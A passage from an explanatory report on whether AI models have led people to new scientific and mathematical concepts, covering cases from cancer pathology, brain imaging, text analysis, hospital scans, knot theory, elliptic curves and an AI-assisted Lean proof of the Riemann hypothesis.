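where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations of the two particles and r is the distance between them. Ignoring the tiny constant and the difference between 1.36 and 1.37, this simplifies to

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy) × (r − 1)/r

A spring's force is proportional to how far it is stretched, r − 1, so the horizontal part of the force is proportional to (r − 1)Δx/r and the vertical part to (r − 1)Δy/r. The network's formula adds 0.60 times the horizontal expression to 1.36 times the vertical one. This sum is proportional to the force along a tilted axis, which works just as well for predicting motion. The formula is correct, but it would be hard to recognise as the law of a spring unless you knew what to look for.

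Training a network first makes the search much easier. If a law has two parts and each could be any of a billion formulas, a direct search must cover 10¹⁸ combinations. Once a network has learned the parts separately, the search covers only two billion formulas. But the method can fail. With electrically charged particles in two dimensions, the true force accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the penalised messages, compared with 95% when the researchers instead limited each message to two numbers.

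They next tried a problem without a known formula, using a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter is at each halo. The extracted formula adds up contributions from neighbouring halos, giving more weight to heavier or closer ones, and adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

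A formula derived from a network is usually less accurate than the network, but the lost accuracy may come from patterns that don't generalise. When Cranmer and colleagues left out the densest 20% of halos and repeated the procedure, they obtained a formula of the same form. On the halos used for training, the network's error was 0.0634 and the formula's was 0.0811. On the dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.0892. Some of what the network had learned evidently did not carry over to other halos, as one would expect of a quirk. This result comes from one simulated dataset. The method suits problems in which things interact in pairs according to a short equation, and no such equation is known for chess manoeuvres that span the whole board.

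### Liking an explanation and using it

Cranmer and colleagues could see why closer and heavier neighbours should matter more, but found other features of their formula less clear. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) makes the general point that a computer can help produce an insight, which people then have to turn into scientific understanding. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof that someone must still rewrite before mathematicians can learn from it.

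A better way to find out whether people have understood an explanation than asking them is to test whether it helps them with cases they have not seen. Asking them, as researchers do when readers rate a chain of thought, measures how much they like the explanation.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used both kinds of measure on six vision models. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders. They then showed people nine images that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions marked, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

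People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, with an average confidence rating of 3.68. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task, 71 on a scale where 50 is chance. An older type of model of similar size, trained on labelled images, scored 86 with a confidence rating of 3.61. People's descriptions of the same feature also agreed less for DINOv2 than for any other model. Researchers who relied on confidence alone would have chosen one of the least understandable models as the best.

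Tests on new cases can mislead too. Earlier studies asked people which of two new images would activate a feature. Colin and colleagues repeated this test with example images that carried almost no information about the feature, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, probably because they could often rule out the wrong image without understanding the feature. The original study had reported 83% for the first model and 80% for the second, but subtracting the new baselines puts the second model ahead.

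All four of the newer, general-purpose models scored lower on the clicking task than the older model of matching size. Performance on three standard vision tasks did not significantly predict any of the interpretability measures, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated. With only six models, this is weak evidence of no relationship. Correlations between performance and the interpretability measures ranged from −0.48 to −0.60 for image classification and from −0.54 to −0.77 for dividing images into regions. More capable models may well be harder to understand, and a larger sample could show it. The results count against the hope that models will become easier to interpret simply by getting better. Whether a feature responded to a small, well-defined part of the image did predict how well people understood it.

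Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found that people misjudge how the sentences in a model's text depend on each other, even though such text looks easier to understand. They took chains of thought from two reasoning models solving school mathematics problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence with randomness switched off. They counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if its meaning changed. Eighty people then answered 50 questions, picking in each the one sentence out of four whose removal would change the later sentence.

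Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% for DeepSeek-R1 but 21% for Qwen3, which is worse than guessing.

In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters". Removing the obvious source, an earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, made no difference, but the model could still find the distance in the question. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did make a difference, probably because that phrase prompted the model to start listing facts.

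The test therefore measures whether people can predict how the model produces its text. Someone who fails it can still learn from the text that the man runs 540 metres a week and check the arithmetic. Levy and colleagues give good reason not to read a chain of thought as a record of how the model works, but their result is little evidence on whether it can teach people about the problem.

### Illusions of understanding

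*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) centers on the gap between confidence and performance. Nobody understands everything alone, so people rely on experts they trust, and they often mistake the experts' understanding for their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, even though they were given no explanation. People make similar mistakes after searching the internet, and students overestimate their knowledge after answering test questions with help from AI.

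A scientist who builds a model that predicts a phenomenon accurately may assume that the model also explains it. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth. They expect scientists to have this illusion with AI, particularly if they treat AI as a superhuman colleague, but accept that such illusions are not unique to AI.

Messeri and Crockett's larger worry is about science as a whole. If AI makes some kinds of research much easier, scientists may drift towards the questions it handles well and come to believe that there are no others, which they call an illusion of exploratory breadth. For example, scientists in a field that relied on formula fitting would find many laws with short equations and might forget to look for any other kind. Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view when it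 reflects the views of its developers and those in its training data. They argue that better models will not remove these risks and may increase them because scientists will trust the models more.

The evidence for the individual illusion comes from experiments, though most of the participants were not scientists. The claims about science as a whole are largely predictions, which Messeri and Crockett support with precedents. For example, online studies led social scientists to use more questionnaires and observe behaviour less.

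The best reply to Messeri and Crockett is that science does not depend on each scientist judging their own understanding correctly. In *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, Devezer and Buzbas (2026) argue that a different article on illusions of understanding mistakes the limitations of individuals for failures of the whole system. The same objection applies to part of Messeri and Crockett's argument. A physicist may overrate their grasp of a formula, but colleagues can still find the error by testing the formula. The objection is much weaker against the illusion of exploratory breadth, because colleagues who all use the same tools are likely to share the same blind spots.

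Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, gives a more practical answer, which is that AI can increase understanding when it increases the skills of individuals or communities. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) adds that people can often still comprehend AI's results, and that the more likely harm from heavy reliance on AI is a weaker ability in the community to work without a particular system. Both points suggest testing people without the AI. The Go professionals pass such a test, because they play their games without the program.

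## Have models' explanations led to new hypotheses in the empirical sciences?

Researchers have drawn hypotheses from models in several sciences and tested some of them on data the models had never seen. Testing a hypothesis in pathology or neuroscience requires new patients or a new experiment, which takes longer and gives noisier results than playing out a chess idea against an engine. Four well-documented cases come from cancer pathology, brain imaging, text analysis and hospital medicine.

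### Tumour cells next to fat

Doctors divide bowel cancer into stages by how far it has spread, but patients at the same stage can have very different outcomes. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a model to predict which patients would die of the disease. They used 27,300 microscope slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III cancer, all from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. One network found the tumour on each slide, and a second computed a risk score from small image patches of that area, without the researchers specifying which tumour features matter.

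The score predicted five-year survival moderately well, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 in two further groups of patients. The AUC is the chance that a patient who died has a higher score than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Features that pathologists already record, such as tumour grade and spread to the lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the scores.

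To find out what explained the rest, the researchers used a different network, which measures how similar two images look, to sort patches into 200 groups. They then measured how much of each group every patient's tumour contained. Together, these amounts explained 73% of the variation in one set of patients and 80% in the other. One group had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next highest was 0.97. Three pathologists examined samples from it and described small clusters of abnormal tumour cells beside fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named this the tumour adipose feature.

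Because the groups came from a different network, the explanation may not be faithful to the prognosis model. The risk score rises with the feature, but that doesn't show how the model calculates the score. This matters little for pathology, because the amount of the feature predicted survival almost as well as the whole model, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with 0.68. Another of the ten groups that best explained the scores consisted of out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour. Focus presumably depends more on the scanning than on the disease, so a group can help to explain a model's scores without being a discovery about cancer.

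People easily learned to spot the new feature. Shown 200 patches, two pathologists identified it with 87% and 90.5% accuracy, and three people who were not pathologists did slightly better, at 90% to 95.5%. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues then tested the feature on new patients in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023). Two pathologists in Italy studied example images, practised on local cases, and scored the slides of 258 patients through an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes.

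The researchers had decided in advance to count the feature as present if it appeared in more than one place. After adjustment for stage, patients with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of those without it. For deaths from the cancer, the ratio was 1.86, but there were only 36 such deaths, and the 95% confidence interval (0.95 to 3.62) includes 1, which would mean no difference. When the researchers compared finer categories, they found all of the extra risk in one of them. The table gives death rates relative to patients without the feature, with 95% confidence intervals.

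| Extent of the feature | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| One spot | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several spots | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The two pathologists agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread. They had therefore learned from a machine to recognize a feature that they could describe and use without its help, and that predicted survival in another country. The chess experiment with the grandmasters showed less. But several researchers worked on both cancer studies, so confirmation from an unconnected team would be more convincing.

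Some of that confirmation comes from pathologists in Augsburg, who independently noticed a similar pattern by eye. In this pattern, cancer cells at the edge of a tumour touch fat cells directly, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. They published it in 2021, the same year as the machine's feature. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked 175 published patches of the machine's feature against the human definition. About 67% met it, including all 25 of the most typical patches, compared with none of 125 patches without the machine's feature.

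The human version, which requires direct contact between tumour and fat, may be better than the machine's broader one. Reitsam and colleagues examined 138 patients whose tumours had no direct contact with fat. About a third showed the machine's broader feature, and their survival was not significantly worse, though so small a study could have missed a modest effect. There is much more evidence for direct contact. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined seven groups totalling 5,932 patients and found that those with direct contact died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others. All of the studies looked back at old cases.

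Other models have produced similar findings. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) describes a model of cancer spread whose most predictive feature was inflamed fat with occasional tumour cells. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), a study of more than 4,000 patients, reports that direct contact between tumour and fat was more common in patients a model had rated as high-risk.

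The Augsburg work makes the machine's feature less novel, but it is the best evidence that the pattern is a property of the cancer and not of one network. On the scale from the first section, the feature is a new variable made from familiar parts. Pathologists had words for tumour cells and for fat, but hadn't scored how close together they were. People supplied the description, the name, the scoring rule and the survival tests, and they still have to explain why the feature matters. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including obesity and a harmful effect of fat cells near the tumour. Reitsam and colleagues found that high activity of two genes involved in handling fatty acids also seemed to be associated with poor survival.

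### Stories for the brain scanner

Brain researchers can test such an explanation by experiment. If a model suggests that some part of the brain responds to talk of food, they can write a story about food and see whether that part responds. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) automated most of this process.

Three people listened to 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. The scanner tracks blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The researchers then took four steps.

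1. They fed the transcripts to a language model and fitted a weighted sum of its internal representations to each voxel's response.
2. They ran a large catalogue of phrases, each one to three words long, through the fitted model and collected those with the highest predicted response.
3. A second language model summarised these phrases as a short explanation, such as "food preparation". The researchers checked that new sentences on this theme also raised the predicted response.
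4. A language model wrote new stories in which each paragraph concentrated on one voxel's explanation, and the same three people read them in the scanner.

Step 3 checks the explanation only against the model, whereas the new stories test it against the brain. Of 51 voxels, 17 in each person, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph than to the others. The average rise was 0.198 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that the largest achievable rise was 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels, so a phrase of a few words produced roughly a quarter to a half of the possible effect.

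Many of the explanations matched what neuroscientists already knew. For example, a region known to respond to bodies got the explanation "body parts". The researchers then tried a harder task, distinguishing three regions that all respond to places. Stories written for any one of them also activated the other two, so the researchers searched for explanations that would single out each region. "Location names" worked for one, and "unappetizing foods" worked for the parahippocampal place area, which is best known for its response to scenes. Stories based on the third explanation, about spatial positions and directions, still activated all three.

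Stories about bad food may share some other property that the parahippocampal place area responds to, so it would be rash to conclude that the region specialises in bad food. Antonello and colleagues similarly doubt the explanation "birthdays" for one voxel, which they think more plausibly responds to something general, such as social gatherings. An experiment of this kind can show that an explanation predicts the brain's response, but a different explanation might predict it equally well.

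The newest findings come from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In two of the participants, the researchers defined 1,117 small candidate areas and kept the 201 where models built on two different language models made similar predictions. They grouped the explanations for these areas into four themes and wrote stories for each. In one person, 47 of 73 areas responded significantly, but in the other only 21 of 128 did. One small area, in a similar place in both people, responded to descriptions of someone noticing or recognising another person, as in "the guard spotted us". Other areas responded to dialogue, times of day and measurements.

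These are new links between known concepts, the weakest grade of novelty, although the link to recognition is surprisingly specific. People chose the regions, ran the scans and connected the result with earlier research on how we understand other people's minds. The experiment covered only two brains, and they would need to repeat it on many more.

The method can also support an old hypothesis. Neuroscientists have claimed that a set of language regions all do the same job. Antonello and colleagues searched for stories that would activate one of these regions while suppressing the rest, and found none. But the search may miss some differences, since it also failed to isolate one of the three place regions.

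### Hypotheses from headlines and speeches

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for collections of text in which each item has an outcome, such as headlines and the clicks they received. A language model turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder converts these into features, only a few of which are active for each text. A regression that penalises using many features then selects those that predict the outcome. A language model compares texts that activate a selected feature with texts that don't, and describes the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

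The description may not match the feature exactly. Movva and colleagues worked out how much a mismatch can cost. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that lack it, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the shares of texts without the feature and without the described property)

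Precision is how often the feature is active when the description applies, and recall is how often the description applies when the feature is active. Suppose headlines with an active feature score 0.60 on average and the others 0.40, so S(feature) is 0.20. The feature is active in 5% of headlines, and its description has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92. Then δ is 0.08/0.95, or about 0.08, and the description must separate the headlines by at least about 0.12. If recall fell to 0.75, δ would be 0.26 and the lower bound would be negative, so it would guarantee nothing. A feature that separates the headlines well can therefore lead to a useless hypothesis if its description fits it poorly.

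Movva and colleagues tested the method on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of the 60 hypotheses it produced, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout.

Many of the hypotheses are unsurprising. Republicans talked about illegal immigration, Democrats criticised tax breaks for the wealthy, and people who planned to return to a restaurant gave it good ratings. These results suggest that the method works, but people could have learned them without it. For two of the datasets, Movva and colleagues also report hypotheses that earlier detailed analyses had missed. Even these are new links between known concepts. The method could hardly produce anything else, because its last step puts every finding into ordinary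 language.

People still have to choose the texts and the outcome, and decide what an association means. The autoencoder trained on congressional speeches learned features for North Dakota and for people called Katie or Kathryn. If one of these predicted a speaker's party, it would probably be because of who held certain seats at the time. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the method so that researchers can account for such factors when they select features.

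It is also unclear how much the autoencoder contributes. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave a language-model agent a searchable store of 26 million internal representations, each with the text it came from. The agent looked up similar representations, guessed what they had in common, subtracted that concept and searched again. On summaries of bills and short Wikipedia passages, it found more of the main concepts than a sparse autoencoder did, without any training. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that methods such as autoencoders do not yet yield insights beyond what a search of their training data could recover. But they used a general-purpose autoencoder, whereas Movva and colleagues train a new one for each dataset. A social scientist can use a good hypothesis whichever method produced it, so the objection matters more for the claim that these models contain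 knowledge that people couldn't get from the texts directly.

### Signs of disease in hospital scans

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to data from Stanford's main hospital. They began with 20,391 abdominal CT scans of 14,652 patients, along with the radiologists' reports and laboratory results. Three existing models turned this data into internal representations, which the autoencoders converted into 4,285 features. A language model then described each feature by comparing 20 patients in whom it was strongly active with 20 in whom it was inactive.

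The researchers tested every feature for an association with each of 141 diseases that doctors first diagnosed one to four years after the scan, making 604,185 pairs. About 30,000 pairs would have met the usual 5% threshold by chance alone, so they used a far stricter one, which 4,463 pairs met. These pairs involved 397 features, which Holland and colleagues call concepts. They then applied the same models and autoencoders, unchanged, to other patients.

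| Where the new patients came from | Patients | Associations tested | Associations that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Stanford hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69%) |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74%) |
| Four Mayo Clinic hospitals | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (55%) |

The Mayo figures leave out laboratory concepts, because too few patients there had laboratory results.

Most of the leading concepts were familiar signs of disease. A concept for a scarred liver with swollen veins, for example, predicted liver cancer in all four groups of patients. But many associations that held up in other groups were still unlikely to point to an independent sign of disease. Fluid in the abdomen predicted many outcomes, largely because serious illnesses such as liver disease cause both the fluid and later complications. To account for such confounders, the researchers adjusted each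 association for ten related concepts and six patient characteristics, including age, smoking and alcohol use. At the original hospital, only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations remained after the adjustment, and 54 of the 68 involving fluid in the abdomen disappeared.

A list of predictors can also miss a cause. Cholesterol is an established cause of heart disease, but the concepts for abnormal cholesterol were not among the main predictors of the disease. Holland and colleagues suspect that many of the patients were taking statins, which lower cholesterol.

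To judge whether the Glyph concepts were new, an AI agent searched 342,647 publications for known predictors of 21 of the diseases and found 411 that the researchers could test in their data. Adding ten of the concepts per disease to these predictors raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774 in new patients. The gains were largest for infections and for metabolic and blood disorders. For Alzheimer's disease, the AUC rose only from 0.840 to 0.842, which could easily be chance. The concepts therefore contain some information that the published predictors lack, but better prediction does not by itself give doctors a new idea.

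Some concepts may be useful because people overlook them. Nearly half of the high-risk concepts from the images did not appear consistently in the radiologists' reports. One was a severely swollen, fluid-filled bowel, which predicted sepsis. Earlier research had connected bowel obstruction with infection, so the biological idea is old, but radiologists could start recording the sign.

The most intriguing concept is I87, which Holland and colleagues describe as an uncharacterised pattern around the liver and bile ducts. It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, across all 11 disease groups, and 52 of these associations remained after adjustment. It was most common in patients whose gallbladder had been removed, but neither gallbladder removal nor liver disease fully explained its predictions. Holland and colleagues suggest that the image model may have learned a visible sign of disease that doctors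 have never recognised.

If they are right, I87 would reach the most demanding grade of novelty, an idea that people have no word for. But I87 predicts two-thirds of the diseases tested, so it may just be a general sign of poor health or heavy medical treatment. Most of its associations held up at the Mayo Clinic, so it is probably not a quirk of one hospital. It could still be a quirk of the image model, because the same model processed every hospital's scans. I87 is already useful as a number, but nobody can learn it as a concept until radiologists can say what to look for on a scan.

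For the other concepts, people have to decide which associations deserve attention and which factors to adjust for. The diagnoses come from billing-style codes, so some patients may already have had a disease that nobody had recorded. Holland and colleagues say that stronger evidence will require studies that follow new patients and diagnose them using agreed criteria.

### Proteins and single cells

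Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record in biology, mainly because they have so far often found what biologists already knew. Posner and colleagues describe work on protein sequence models such as ESM-2, in which autoencoders recovered features for binding sites and recurring structures. These features show that a model trained only on sequences can develop biologically meaningful concepts. They also give some reason to examine the features that nobody can name, though they are not themselves new hypotheses.

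Models of gene activity in single cells have been more disappointing. Researchers examined attention patterns in Geneformer and scGPT to see how much each model draws on one gene when it processes another. The patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. Two genes can rise and fall together because a third controls both, so a biologist who took the patterns as evidence of control would be misled. These models have also been no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. The attention results are not direct evidence against autoencoders, which are a different method.

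### Do the ideas survive being carried out?

There is also more direct evidence against language models as a source of new ideas. Reviewers had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) asked 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Once reviewers saw the finished projects, their scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the experts' ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared.

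The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have similar weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

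The best reply is that both studies tested what models produce when asked to do research. The hypotheses about tumours and brain regions came from models fitted to slides and scans, and the language model in the brain study had to summarise a pattern, not invent one. The support for these hypotheses also came from data, not from anyone's opinion of how promising they sounded. Patients with widespread tumour cells beside fat died sooner, and most of the chosen voxels responded to their stories. Si and colleagues' result is a good reason to judge ideas, including human ones, by such tests.

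Reusing existing ideas is also less of a problem than it seems. The tumour adipose feature combines two things that every pathologist can recognise, and it still predicted survival in new patients. But these points do not rebut the objection that models rarely produce new kinds of ideas. HypotheSAEs and the brain study can only produce explanations in existing words, and I87, the best candidate for a concept those words don't capture, has no agreed meaning.

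A model that offers many mediocre hypotheses can also be useful if researchers can test them easily, as they can with headlines. In the brain study, each test needed time in a scanner, and about one in five voxels failed to respond as predicted. In medicine, a proper test can take years and involve thousands of patients, so someone still has to choose which few of Glyph's 1,198 surviving associations are worth testing.

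## Has mathematics gained new concepts from AI?

In mathematics, a proof covers every case, so researchers can settle whether a pattern is general or a quirk of the model without waiting for new patients or brain scans. A few times, a trained model has led people to a pattern that they could name, explain and at least partly prove. More recently, AI has produced proofs of famous conjectures. These proofs are certainly correct, but nobody can yet explain them in full.

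### A new quantity for knots

The clearest success comes from *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), in which Davies, Veličković and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians including András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of Oxford.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the loop bends or stretches. One algebraic invariant is the signature, a whole number that sets a lower limit on how many times a knot must pass through itself before it comes undone. Many knots, called hyperbolic knots, also have geometric invariants, such as the volume and certain lengths in the natural curved geometry of the space around the knot. Juhász and Lackenby suspected that the algebraic and geometric invariants were connected, but did not know how.

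The DeepMind researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time on knots it had not seen. They then calculated how much a tiny change in each input changed the network's error, averaged over many knots. Three inputs affected the error clearly more than the others, and a network given only those three was about as accurate.

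All three describe the surface of a tube around the knot. Cutting this surface open gives a flat parallelogram. One side is the meridian, a short loop around the tube, and the other is the longitude, which runs along the knot. Mathematicians write the two sides as complex numbers, μ for the meridian and λ for the longitude, and choose the directions so that λ is an ordinary real number. The three inputs were λ and the two parts of μ. From these, the mathematicians defined a new invariant of a knot K, the natural slope:

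slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Re means the real part. If λ is 20 and μ is 1 + 2i, for example, then λ/μ is 4 − 8i and the slope is 4. In the data, the slope was usually close to twice the signature σ, so a knot with these measurements would probably have a signature of about 2.

The team first conjectured that the gap between the two could grow only in proportion to the volume of the space around the knot:

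|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Several large datasets agreed with this conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians found counterexamples by building knots from a special family of braids. They then proved a corrected version, in which a single constant c works for every hyperbolic knot:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The injectivity radius, inj(K), is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed loop. Halving the radius makes the permitted gap eight times as large. In a companion paper, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, Davies, Juhász, Lackenby and Tomašev also proved a version that adjusts the slope for short loops and keeps the simpler dependence on volume. They applied the inequality to other questions about knots, so the natural slope meets this report's definition of a concept. On the first section's scale of novelty, it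 is a new variable built from known quantities.

The network showed that the signature could be predicted, and it pointed to three inputs. People asked the question, chose the list of inputs, defined the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. They needed the proof because a network can also predict well by a trick that depends on how its inputs are written, as one trained on greatest common divisors did.

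Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) that the network played a small role in the knot result and that conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. He gave deep learning more credit for the paper's other result, in representation theory. Later work partly supports him. In *KAN* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues predicted the signature with 81.6% accuracy using a network with about 200 adjustable numbers, compared with about 300,000 in DeepMind's.

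The best reply is that conventional statistics had been available for decades and nobody had found the connection. Davies and colleagues were surprised that such a simple one had been overlooked in a well-studied field. But perhaps nobody had looked. If so, much of the credit belongs to the decision to compare the two kinds of invariant across a large collection of knots, and Davis is probably right that a simpler method would then have found the slope, though knot theory gained a concept either way.

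### Murmurations

Another pattern came from elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + x + 1. For a prime number p, number theorists count the pairs of remainders on division by p that solve the equation, then add one for a "point at infinity". They subtract this total from p + 1 to get a number called aₚ. For p = 5, eight pairs solve this equation, so the total is 9 and a₅ is 6 − 9 = −3. A curve's rank, which measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions, is generally much harder to find than aₚ.

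Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that fairly simple classifiers could predict an elliptic curve's rank from a list of its aₚ values. To find out how, Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged aₚ over many curves of the same rank and similar complexity, and plotted the averages against p. The averages rose and fell in a wave, and curves of rank 0 and rank 1 produced opposite waves. The four published the pattern in *Murmurations of elliptic curves* (2022), naming it after the shapes that flocks of starlings make.

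In *Murmurations* (2023), Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for a similar wave in modular forms, a much larger family of functions. Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form, but few modular forms come from elliptic curves. Her average over the whole family therefore does not prove the original pattern for elliptic curves. Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov proved that murmurations also occur in Dirichlet characters, which are periodic functions used to study primes.

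Murmurations were arguably more novel than the natural slope, because mathematicians had no word for the pattern and, after naming it, found it in new places. But the classifiers mainly gave people a reason to look. The wave pattern appears in a plot of simple averages, which anyone with a table of elliptic curves could have drawn without a model.

### A proof without an explanation

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

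ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers s. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This amounts to a claim that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to the zeta function. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it consists of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the proof language Lean. Alpöge released no readable paper with it.

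The next day, developers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files, two independent tools confirmed that the files proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. Formal proofs show that two of those programs cannot accept an invalid proof.

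These checks leave almost no doubt that the hypothesis is true, but they do not explain why. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge's announcement sketched the argument, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the sketch made no sense to experts in the field. One expert told the magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

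Even the length of the written version is uncertain. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a "joke". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source, so the number of lines of Lean is a more reliable guide to the proof's size.

### What people have extracted so far

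The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki mapped the argument in an illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). At its centre is a sum over prime numbers, which for the zeta function is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p when n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. At y = 10, the three terms are about 9.114, −23.026 and 15.772, so G(10) is about 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) must stay within about 0.046√y of log 2π, or about 1.84. At y = 10, that limit is about 0.15, and the actual difference is about 0.02.

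The proof doesn't establish such a tight limit directly. It has three stages:

1. **Arithmetic.** The proof combines sums of this kind and shows that the total at x is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. The bound holds throughout certain windows that run from a number Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such windows for arbitrarily large Y.
2. **Analysis.** Suppose zeta had a zero with a real part above 1/2. A standard integral, the Mellin transform, would turn this zero into a point where the transformed sum becomes infinite. The bound on the windows rules out any such point.
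3. **Symmetry.** The zeros come in pairs on either side of the line where the real part is 1/2. Since none lie to the right of the line, none lie to the left, and they must all be on it.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the arithmetic. The proof gets the bound from a chain of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For x = 1,000,000, the chain has about a thousand lifts.

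Within two weeks, several people had produced shorter versions, mostly with AI. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the Lean code with Claude. Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, wrote a guide with three AI systems. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a readable account. Holtz (2026) then gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on Sernau and Rubinstein's work.

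| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | About 17 million lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's Lean proof | About 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Thirteen numbered hypotheses |
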